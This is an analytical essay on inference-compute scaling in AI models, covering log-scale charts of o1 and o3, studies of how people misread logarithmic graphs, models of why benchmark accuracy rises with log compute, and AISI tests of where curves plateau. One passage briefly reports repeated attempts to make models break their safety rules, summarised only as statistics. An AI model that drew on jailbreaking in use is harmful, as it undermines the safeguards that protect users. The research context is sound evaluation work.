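OpenAI labeled the horizontal axes of the o1 chart "log scale", so readers familiar with log scales can see that each equal step along them multiplies the compute. Because the axes have no numbers, readers can't tell how much compute the gains required, but that would also be true if the axes were linear.

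A linear axis would have made the o3 chart almost useless. ARC Prize's January 2025 estimates run from $0.43 to $3,400 per puzzle. On a linear axis ten centimetres wide, all three o1 results would be within a twentieth of a millimetre of the left edge, and o3's low setting would be about half a millimetre further on. The chart would show that o3's high setting was expensive, but readers could not see how o1's score changed with cost.

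This is one of the usual reasons for choosing a logarithmic scale. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) mention it in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, and also mention that such a scale shows relative change. Both apply to compute, which developers often increase by multiples.

Ord calls charts with a logarithmic x-axis very unusual and associates them with outputs that barely respond to their inputs. They are more common than that suggests, since pharmacologists routinely plot a drug's effect against the logarithm of its dose. Ord recommends that AI companies add more lines to the same chart, and doesn't ask them to give up the logarithmic axis.

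Therefore, only readers who overlook the axis label or don't understand it will miss that each equal gain takes more compute than the last. Experiments would be needed to find out how many readers do.

### Exponential cost and brute force

When computer scientists call the computation a task needs exponential, they usually mean that it grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For example, if a program searches for a secret key by trying every possible string of binary digits, each extra digit doubles the number of possibilities, so 60 extra digits multiply the work by about a billion billion. Keys can always be made longer, so for any computer, some keys are too long to find this way.

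When a score rises in a straight line on a log-x chart, compute grows exponentially with the score, while the questions stay the same size. In the worked example, a gain of 60 percentage points multiplies the compute by 100, which may be expensive but is hardly intractable. The score also cannot rise by more than 100 points, although researchers replace a benchmark with a harder one once models do well on it, and the climb starts again. Still, exponential growth in compute does not by itself put a task out of reach.

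The comparison with brute force is better supported. Ord cites experiments with repeated sampling, in which researchers run a model many times on each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. This is plainly brute force, and it also gives a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. But Ord concedes that refined methods can also require exponentially more compute, and he guesses that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

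If clever methods and brute force can both produce the same line, OpenAI's chart gives little evidence about whether o1 uses its extra compute cleverly. o3's high setting on ARC-AGI-1 is closer to brute force, because the extra compute went into making more attempts at each puzzle.

### Budgets that grow every year

Logarithmic returns turn into steady progress if the budget grows exponentially. At 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, a budget that grows fourfold a year buys 30 × log10(4), or about 18 points a year. A model would climb from 20% to 80% in a little over three years. The gains depend heavily on how the budget grows:

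| Growth of the compute budget | Points gained in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold every year | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Twofold every year | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 20% every year | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| The starting budget added again every year | 9 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

A 20% annual budget increase, generous by most companies' standards, adds less than two and a half points here. Increasing the budget by a fixed amount each year eventually yields even smaller gains, because each addition is a smaller share of the total.

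Fourfold annual growth cannot last long. A company that spends $1 million a year on inference would be spending about $1 billion after five years and $1 trillion after ten. Cheaper hardware delays the problem. Ord's essay puts the fall in the price of compute at a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, spending would reach about $190 million after five years and $36 billion after ten.

The compute behind the leading models has grown exponentially so far. Fogelson and colleagues expect that growth to persist only if revenue rises fast enough with scale to justify the expense, so they call AI revenue a "singularly important metric".

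Ord accepts much of this. *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord's essay on training, attributes the enthusiasm of Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two early champions of larger models, to the room they saw for spending more. A large company could afford experiments thousands of times larger than any before, and the benefits might be worth far more than the cost. Ord adds that financial returns could rise much faster than benchmark scores, so that the returns from each generation of models fund the next until power, chips or data run short.

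OpenAI has described a similar cycle, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. One objection is that a model's value may not rise as fast as its cost. If a model can handle a task twice as long as before, and a person would charge by the hour for that task, the model saves its user twice as much, which would not cover a fourfold increase in cost. But hourly wages may be a poor guide to the value of work that few people can do.

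Moore's law also depended on growing inputs. Chips improved steadily over time while manufacturers made exponentially more of them. In many industries, unit costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. A chart of chip costs against cumulative production would need a logarithmic horizontal axis too. The returns were better, though, because percentage cuts in cost can compound for decades, while a benchmark score can rise by at most 100 percentage points.

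Growing budgets are a good reason to expect scores to keep rising for some years, but the progress will still be expensive. The o1 chart doesn't show how fast anyone's budget is growing.

### When one answer is worth a large bill

Most users pay for inference again with every new question. But once a model has found a proof of an open mathematical conjecture, other people can check it and use it without paying for the search again, just as a trained model can answer many questions without being trained again.

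Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has used this kind of reasoning to argue that inference compute can still grow a great deal. A typical query costs about a penny, while people would pay millions of dollars for solutions to some problems. That gap leaves room for at least eight tenfold increases in spending.

Whether a given slope is good value depends on how much a solution is worth to the buyer. Suppose that solving a problem is worth $1 million, and that the chance of success follows the line in the worked example, from 20% for $1,000 to 80% for $100,000. The extra $99,000 buys 60 percentage points, which are worth $600,000 on average. Even the last ten points, which cost about $54,000, are worth $100,000. If the same solution were worth only $10,000, the best budget would be about $1,300, and an 80% chance would cost ten times the value of the solution.

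The example holds only if a line plotted from benchmark scores also applies to a single problem, and it may not. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, some of them much easier than others. A model that scores 80% on a benchmark may have no chance of settling a particular conjecture, however much compute it uses.

The cost of a solution should also include failed attempts. If a laboratory spends $100,000 on each of 50 open problems and solves one, that solution cost $5 million. A fair test of this defence of expensive inference would need the total spent on all the attempts and an estimate of the answer's value.

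### How people read the o1 and o3 charts

Ord reports seeing many people get excited because they misread the results, but gives no names or examples. In one written example of such a misreading, an explainer on reasoning models claimed that o1 could think 100 times longer than normal and get "linear increases in accuracy" on coding problems. A reader on a discussion forum asked whether the gains weren't only logarithmic, since the horizontal axis was a log scale, and another commenter agreed that the explainer had misread the graph.

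The author's correction contained another slip: it called for "logarithmic increases" in compute to get linear gains in accuracy, when the increases have to be exponential. Although the author described the chart wrongly, they did not draw an exaggerated conclusion from it. The same reply described inference scaling as not especially explosive and mainly a way to get more advanced capabilities one or two years early.

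Some enthusiastic readers understood the axis. One early technical overview of o1 called its inference scaling remarkable and claimed that it removed one of the last hard barriers to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). The overview also repeated Brown's estimate of eight tenfold increases in spending, so its optimism came from how much further spending could rise. Ord might still think the overview too optimistic, but a linear axis would not have changed its author's mind.

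The o3 chart was easier to misread. Ord thought most people took it to show that o3 was much better than o1, or even that it had reached human performance. They saw the best score rise from 32% to 88% and took this to be three months of progress. Ord estimated that it was closer to five years' worth, because o3's high setting cost about 1,000 times too much to be economical and the cost of a given result had been falling about fourfold a year. If the cost fell tenfold a year, as Altman describes, the estimate would be three years.

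Ignoring the extra compute was a mistake, but a reader could make it with any kind of axis. Someone who saw only the two scores in a headline would make the same mistake without seeing a chart.

Whether people overrated AI progress as a whole is a separate question, and a reader who misunderstood the o1 chart could still make a better forecast than one who understood it. In an interview with Ord for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the host Rob Wiblin said that people who expected larger training runs to stop being worthwhile had very likely been right. But he thought pessimists about AI progress had probably been wrong on balance, because companies found other things to scale.

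### Experiments on reading logarithmic graphs

No published experiment seems to have tested how people read log-x charts of AI performance. The closest evidence comes from studies of graphs with a logarithmic vertical axis, most of them about COVID-19.

In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 US residents to see the country's cumulative COVID-19 deaths on a linear or a logarithmic scale. They then asked which of two roughly week-long periods had the larger increase in deaths. Their article about the experiment, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), reports that 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. Their regression implies that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic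 group correctly answered a similar question about an invented infection.

People who guessed between the two periods would be right about half the time, so a score of 10% suggests that most of the logarithmic group misread the graph in the same way, probably by comparing the heights of the two rises as if the scale were linear. The logarithmic group were about as confident in their answers as the linear group. They had also read a short explanation of the scale, modelled on the ones in the *New York Times*, so a "log scale" label may not help the general public much.

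One weakness of the experiment is that both questions are about absolute increases, which are easy to see on a linear scale. A reader of the article objected that a logarithmic graph might work better for other questions, such as whether the spread of the disease was slowing, and Romano and colleagues agreed that they could not rule this out.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested 95 students in Lithuania on several kinds of question. When asked on which of two days an outbreak had grown more, 95% of the students with a linear graph were right, compared with 42% of those with a logarithmic one. But when asked which of two other countries a growing outbreak was more likely to follow, 96% of those with the logarithmic graph were right, compared with 60% of those with the linear one. Computer science students did no better overall than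 foreign language students, although they gained more from a short lesson on the scales.

Ecologists also often misread logarithmic graphs. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. On their overall measure, 93% interpreted the graphs correctly when both axes were linear and 56% when both were logarithmic. On one item, the figures were 86% and 9%. *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, a behind-the-scenes account of the project, adds that respondents' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to their understanding of them. It also reports that a journal rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee had misread its logarithmic axes. The team did not test graphs with only one logarithmic axis.

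Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, found that misreading a logarithmic graph can change what people think about its subject. In one of their studies, with 265 participants, people rated the growth of COVID-19 cases at 5.3 out of 7 on linear graphs and 4.5 on logarithmic ones. Only 43% could identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph. In another, with 739 participants, a video of under two minutes explaining the scale reduced the effect but did not remove it. The evidence that logarithmic graphs made people's forecasts less accurate was weaker, because the tests planned in advance found no significant difference.

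Sevi and colleagues showed 2,500 Canadians a linear graph of COVID-19 cases, a logarithmic one or no graph, and found essentially the same support for staying at home in all three groups. They suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen plenty of such graphs. The same might be true of people who follow AI closely.

The most common mistake in these experiments was to treat equal distances on a logarithmic scale as equal amounts. In a graph of an epidemic, this mistake makes the outbreak seem to grow more slowly than it does. On a log-x chart, the logarithmic axis shows compute, so the same mistake would make compute seem to grow more slowly than it does, as Ord's argument implies.

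A related mistake has the opposite effect. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked students to read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, and many answered 500 when the correct answer was 300. A reader who did this with a dollar axis would think a result between two labels cost more than it did. The experiments therefore make it likely that many people misread log-x charts, but they don't show that every misreading makes the model look better.

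## Why accuracy often rises in a straight line on a log-x chart

A benchmark contains many tasks, and some need far more compute than others. That difference alone can produce a straight line on a log-x chart, even if the model works the same way at every budget.

### Tasks with different thresholds

Suppose each task has a compute threshold, and the model fails below it and succeeds at or above it. The model's accuracy with a compute budget of C per task is then the share of tasks whose thresholds are no higher than C.

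If ten tasks have compute thresholds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 units, each doubling of the budget adds one solved task, or 10 percentage points. The log-x chart then shows a straight line with a slope of about 33 points per tenfold increase. If the thresholds were instead 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 500, the line would curve upward, because doubling the budget from 50 to 100 would add one task, the next doubling two and the one after that four. An exact straight line requires thresholds that are evenly spaced in the logarithm of compute, and its slope is the share of tasks whose thresholds lie within a tenfold range.

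In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt on seven benchmarks. For each successful attempt on a right-or-wrong task, they recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first got the answer right. Their curves show the share of attempts that had succeeded within each token budget. An attempt keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so the curve can never fall, but nothing in the method makes it straight.

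On cybersecurity tasks, accuracy often rises in a roughly straight line on a log-x chart. AISI reported in March 2026 that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. In later tests, about 8% of its cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million.

Thresholds on a real benchmark are unlikely to be perfectly even. A bell-shaped spread is more natural. The compute a task needs may be the product of several unrelated factors, such as the number of steps, the tokens per step and the number of false starts. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many unrelated quantities tend towards a bell curve. Accuracy is then

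A = Φ((log10(C) − m) / s)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the thresholds, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. As C grows, this formula traces an S-curve on a log-x chart.

Suppose again that the climb from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the compute, which is 2 on the logarithmic scale. On a bell curve, 20% and 80% lie 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the middle, so the 1.68 standard deviations between them equal 2 and s is about 1.19. Going from 80% to 90% takes 0.44 standard deviations, or 0.52 on the logarithmic scale, which is about 3.3 times the compute. Going from 90% to 99% takes 1.04 standard deviations, or about 17 times the compute.

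| Accuracy | Compute on a straight line | Compute on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 215 | 333 |
| 99% | 430 | 5,800 |

Between 20% and 80%, the two curves are never more than 1.3 percentage points apart. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, luck in the choice of tasks can easily move a score near 50% by 5 points, so a chart of the middle range could not show which curve was right. The difference matters to anyone who needs 99% accuracy, which requires more than 13 times as much compute on the S-curve as on the straight line.

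The slope of the S-curve is about 34 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at 50% accuracy, 24 at 80%, 15 at 90% and 2 at 99%. In the Forethought essay, Ord expects the o1 data to follow the same pattern, steepest near 50%. A single slope quoted for a whole chart therefore depends partly on which scores the chart covers. The formula also assumes that the model can eventually solve every task. If it can't solve some tasks with any amount of compute, the curve flattens below 100%.

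### Longer tasks need more tokens

The thresholds vary so widely partly because some tasks are bigger than others. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that models use more tokens on bigger tasks because there is more work to do.

AISI measured how the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a task takes a skilled human. It used 211 software tasks from METR, with data from 20 models, and 78 of its own cyber tasks, with data from 11. In the cyber tasks, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. For each task, AISI compared the human time with the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed. The number of tokens grew roughly as the human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

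This relation can produce a straight line from a spread of human times. In a hypothetical benchmark, human times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), so each tenfold range contains a third of the tasks. If the exponent is 1.0, the token thresholds also cover a 1,000-fold range, and accuracy rises 33 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the exponent is 0.7, the thresholds cover only a 126-fold range, and accuracy rises 48 points per tenfold increase. AISI uses the relation to explain why benchmark curves can keep rising smoothly, because each larger budget reaches "another slice of tasks".

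AISI says the variation around this trend is significant and that human time is an imperfect proxy for difficulty. It also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures grow faster than even an exponent of 1.0 would give, so they can only be rough illustrations.

Using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task removes some of the tokens wasted on unproductive reasoning, but it can bias the exponent in either direction. Tasks that no model solved are missing, and they probably include many of the ones that need the most tokens, which would make the exponent look too small. Easy tasks have more successful runs to choose from, so their shortest one is more likely to be unusually lucky, which would make the exponent look too large.

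Data from a different field give a similar exponent. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses mathematical puzzles from a website where people solve them by writing programs. It compares the tokens GPT-5.4 generated per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. The exponent is 0.644, a little below AISI's range, and human time accounts for 54% of the variation in tokens on a logarithmic scale. The fit covers only problems the model got right at least half the time. Problems with lower success rates would have required more tokens per correct answer, because tokens from failed attempts are included.

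The time a task takes a person predicts the compute it needs well enough to help explain a smooth curve across hundreds of tasks, but it predicts the compute for any particular task poorly.

### Trying again many times

Repeated sampling uses more compute by making more attempts at a problem, without doing more work on each one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this method and the source of the experiments that Ord compared with o1.

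They ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Some of the gains were very large:

| Model | Benchmark | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (faults in real software) | 15.9% | 56% after 250 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% after 10,000 |
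| Pythia-160M | MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.27% | 57% after 10,000 |

At the time, the best system limited to one attempt solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek's model beat that score with 250 attempts per problem, gaining an average of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. Pythia-160M has only 160 million weights, so its 57% on MATH reflects repeated attempts more than mathematical skill. But all eight Pythia models failed every problem in CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

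Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, often rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Turning coverage into accuracy requires a way to recognise a correct answer, which software tests and proof checkers provide for some tasks. For ordinary mathematics questions, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the largest gain from any of their selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

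### Why the average falls more slowly than any single problem

Let p be the chance that the model solves a particular problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is

(1 − p)^k

The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 20% after 22 attempts, 50% after 69 and 80% after 160. On a log-x chart, this is a steep S-curve that climbs from 20% to 80% with about 7 times the compute. For small p, the chance reaches 50% after about 0.7/p attempts, so success goes from unlikely to likely around that number.

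If coverage on a benchmark takes 100 times as many attempts to rise from 20% to 80%, the problems must therefore have very different values of p. The next table gives the coverage of three invented benchmarks. In the first, every problem has the same p. In the second, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the third, the logarithm of p is evenly spread, so there are as many problems with p between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 10% and 100%.

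| Attempts per problem | Every p is 1% | p evenly spread from 0 to 1 | log p evenly spread from 0.01% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 91% | 32% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 56% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 99.9% | 80% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.99% | 98% |

In the second benchmark, the average failure rate is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p from 0 to 1:

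∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

The average failure rate is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. Each problem's own failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the average falls only about as fast as 1/k because the easy problems are solved early, leaving a harder set for each later attempt. The problems still unsolved after 9 attempts have an average chance of success per attempt, p, of 9%. After 99 attempts, that average is about 1%.

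Results on this second benchmark follow a power law but don't form a straight line on a log-x chart, since half of its problems are solved on the first attempt. Results on the third form an almost straight line from 1 to 1,000 attempts, rising 21 to 24 points with each tenfold increase in attempts, as in a slightly blurred version of the evenly spread threshold model.

Both cases depend on how many problems have a very small p. Suppose that, near zero, the density of problems with a given p is proportional to p^(b − 1). After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/k and has probably failed at those with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p less than 1/k. Adding up the density from 0 to 1/k shows that this share is proportional to k^(−b). Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the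 exact calculation in *More Bang for the Buck*. If the density is c · p^(b − 1), the failure rate approaches c · Γ(b) · k^(−b) as k grows, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The evenly spread case has b = 1 and c = 1, which gives 1/k.

The exponent b sets how quickly problems become rarer as they get harder. Each tenfold lower range of p contains 10^(−b) times as many problems as the range above it, or a tenth as many at b = 1. Meir and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for a small Llama model on programming problems, so each range there contains 46% as many as the one above. If b were zero, every range would contain the same number and the line would be straight. Small exponents therefore give curves that bend slowly, and Meir and colleagues note that values below 1 are more common.

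Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out this explanation for the results in *Large Language Monkeys*. Brown and colleagues had fitted their curves with a formula equivalent to

−ln(coverage) = a · k^(−b)

When coverage is close to 100%, the left-hand side nearly equals the failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues asked how this power law could arise when each problem's failure rate falls exponentially. They proved that a density proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero produces a power law with exponent b and that, under mild conditions, only such a density can produce one.

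Their mathematics data came from the earlier study, in which Pythia models attempted 128 problems from MATH. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over the problems followed a power law. The single-attempt success rates had the required tail of very small values, and in many cases even the largest was only about 1% or 10%. Schaeffer and colleagues then estimated b from the distribution of these success rates alone, and their estimates closely matched the exponents fitted to the coverage curves.

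That match is better evidence than the exponential fall on each problem, which follows from arithmetic if the attempts are independent. But with 10,000 attempts per problem, nobody can distinguish a p of one in a million from a p of zero, and the theorem is about values of p that close to zero.

An exception in another data set supports the explanation. Researchers repeatedly tried to get several models to break their safety rules, and the failure rate of these attempts mostly followed a power law. One Llama model broke its rules on every prompt within the allowed attempts. It had no tail of prompts with very small success rates, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

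Schaeffer and colleagues can only guess why benchmarks have so many hard problems. They suggest that benchmark designers may deliberately choose a range of difficulty, avoiding problems that are much too easy or too hard. They also suggest that researchers may select for results that form a neat pattern, because they find those results more interesting.

The formula also shows that the middle of a curve is a poor guide to its end. With b at 0.43, coverage climbs from 20% to 80% with 100 times the attempts, as in the worked example, and passes 55% halfway along the logarithmic axis. Above 80%, the formula predicts that further gains need much more compute than under the bell-shaped model. Going from 80% to 90% takes 5.7 times the compute instead of 3.3, and going from 90% to 99% takes about 240 times instead of 17. A few points between 20% and 80% would not reliably distinguish the two models,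 even though their estimates of the compute needed to reach 99% differ by a factor of more than 20.

### What a slope depends on

The same straight line can come from a model that needs long chains of reasoning for bigger tasks, from one that makes thousands of short attempts, or from a mixture of the two. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) treats reasoning as a partly random path through a network of learned skills. This framework covers both single chains of thought and repeated attempts, and it reproduces accuracy that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

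The scoring rule is better evidence than the straight line of whether o1 was using brute force. The o1 chart shows accuracy with one answer per problem, whereas coverage counts a problem as solved if any of thousands of attempts is right. When Llama-3-8B had to settle on one answer, it gained less than one percentage point from its last 100-fold increase in attempts. If o1 had only been guessing repeatedly, it would also have needed a good way to recognise its right guesses. This suggests that o1 was doing something better than plain brute force, although the comparison is imperfect because Llama-3-8B is a much weaker model and was tested on different problems.

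Results for individual problems would be more informative than the average. If each attempt is independent and solves a given problem with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts should be 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is small, raising that chance from 20% to 80% takes about 7 times as many attempts. If a model went from almost never solving a problem to almost always solving it when its budget doubled, repeated independent attempts could not explain the change.

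The slope also depends on the tasks, even when the model stays the same. If a developer doubles the size of the benchmark in the worked example by adding tasks that the model solves at any budget, the accuracy range changes from 20%–80% to 60%–90%, and the slope drops from 30 points per tenfold increase to 15. If the developer instead keeps only the tasks with thresholds between 10 and 100 units, the slope rises to 100 points.

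Real benchmarks differ by even more. McFadyen and colleagues gave the same six models larger budgets on several of them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, ten times the tokens added 12 percentage points on average, though there were only 12 problems and the models differed widely. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, more than 600 times the tokens added 0.3 points.

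How compute is counted also matters. A coverage chart usually counts all k attempts for every problem, even for problems the model solved on the first attempt. By that count, reaching 99% coverage takes 99 attempts per problem when p is evenly spread from 0 to 1. If a checker stops work on each problem as soon as the model solves it, the average is only 5.2 attempts.

Meir and colleagues found that the order of the attempts can make a similar difference. In one method, the model keeps trying a problem until it solves it and then moves on, so a very hard problem can use up the whole budget. In the other, the model tries each unsolved problem once, then goes round again. On SWE-bench Lite, the second method reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts, which moved the curve left. Meir and colleagues reused the attempts that Brown and colleagues had recorded in 2024, so the gain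 did not come from a better model.

When the tasks and the counting method stay the same, different models can have very similar slopes. Brown and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family and found that their coverage followed S-curves of nearly the same shape, some further to the right than others. To rise from one level of coverage to another, each model had to multiply its number of attempts by about the same factor, but smaller models needed more attempts to reach the first level.

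## Where the curves flatten or turn down

Some curves plotted against a logarithmic compute axis flatten long before accuracy approaches 100%, and a few turn down. Testers can find where a curve flattens only by giving models much more compute than benchmarks usually allow, as McFadyen and colleagues at AISI did in June 2026.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

On five of their seven benchmarks, they tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback and five without. With feedback, the model was told whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct one. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In both cases, the model could revise and resubmit its answer up to 999 times.

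Two other rules affect the results. When an attempt's text passed 130,000 tokens, the model's summary of the earlier part replaced it, so an attempt could run longer than the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). The attempt ended if the model kept submitting the same answer.

The budgets cover the tokens a model reads as well as the ones it writes. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens of earlier work at every step, it uses 10 million tokens in 100 steps, so these budgets allow less work than they seem to.

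The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the largest one tested. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many academic fields, TerminalBench has command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro has tasks that require changing real software. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain and spread (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
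|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, the gains on TerminalBench and FrontierMath are not far apart. TerminalBench's total gain is much smaller mainly because its budget grew by only 37%. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little headroom beyond the usual budgets, but for TerminalBench this depends mostly on the starting budget. Its usual limits are set in minutes and hours, which convert to anywhere from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. AISI's later summary of this work starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of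 about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million.

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains across models is almost as large as the average gain, so some models probably gained very little and others 20 points or more.

### A lenient test for a plateau

To decide whether a curve was still rising when the budget ran out, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

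g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log10(2)

Here, g is the slope over the last doubling of tokens, in percentage points per tenfold increase. A curve counts as having reached a plateau if g is below 1. Since log10(2) is about 0.3, a curve is still rising by this measure if the last doubling added more than about 0.3 points.

That threshold is low compared with the 30 points in the worked example. A model with a slope just above 1 would need about 100 million tokens per attempt to score one point higher than it does at 10 million, and about a billion to score two points higher, which few users would pay for.

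A curve can also pass the threshold because of one or two lucky attempts. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes during the last doubling add 0.4 points, which makes g about 1.3. On FrontierMath, with only 12 problems, one success in 60 attempts during that doubling makes g 5.5. "Still rising" is therefore weak evidence that more compute would be worth buying. McFadyen and colleagues call the threshold a descriptive convention. It is more reliable for identifying flat curves, since a curve that fails such an easy test is close to flat over that range.

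| Benchmark | Largest budget (tokens) | Models still improving at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 10 million | All six |
| Short cyber tasks | 50 million | All ten |
| Cyber range (one long task) | 100 million | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | Most newer models; the two oldest levelled off earlier |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | Two of six with feedback, one of six without |
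| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | Some, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench | 10 million | None; all levelled off within 16,000 tokens |

Some of these plateaus mostly represent attempts that had already ended. On HealthBench without feedback, every attempt ended because the model was repeating itself, before it had used up its 10 million tokens. Repetition also ended 98% of the attempts on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. These plateaus show that the models had run out of new answers, but not what they could have done with 10 million tokens of fresh work. On TerminalBench, 34% of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens, so it is more plausible that a larger budget would have helped there.

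### Right answers that models later abandon

If an attempt gets credit for any right answer it produces, the curve can never fall. This scoring is fair when software tests or a proof checker can recognise the right answer, because the user can stop there. A patient asking for medical advice has no such checker and will probably act on the last answer.

McFadyen and colleagues rescored the attempts without feedback, counting only the first answer or only the last. Scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not drop, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, a second model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

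A curve can also fall when each budget gets a fresh run. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, running five models at several context budgets on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks from seven existing benchmarks. If an agent tried to finish before using up its budget, they told it to keep working. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start.

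Individual tasks switched back and forth between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. Li and colleagues suggest that the growing text may interfere with reasoning that was right earlier, or that a fresh run may take a different path by chance. Chance alone would produce a lot of switching, so a single pair of runs could look like a plateau or a fall. To allow for this, they compare the same tasks at neighbouring budgets and calculate a lower confidence bound for the average gain. This is stricter than AISI's test, which does not account for chance.

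Forcing an agent to continue after it would have stopped is also unlike ordinary use. A user who raises the maximum budget still lets the agent finish early, and would probably see smaller falls than these.

### Cyber tasks up to 100 million tokens

Cyber tasks are the clearest case of curves that keep rising. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports runs of up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and runs of up to 1,000 turns by the security company Irregular on its own tasks. AISI's steady gain per doubling comes from these runs, in which models solved some tasks only after more than 10 million tokens. According to AISI, the samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to measure success rates precisely.

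Attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget based on the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In their data, it falls at first because very small budgets produce almost no successes, then rises because the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the low point to measure a model's capability without overspending.

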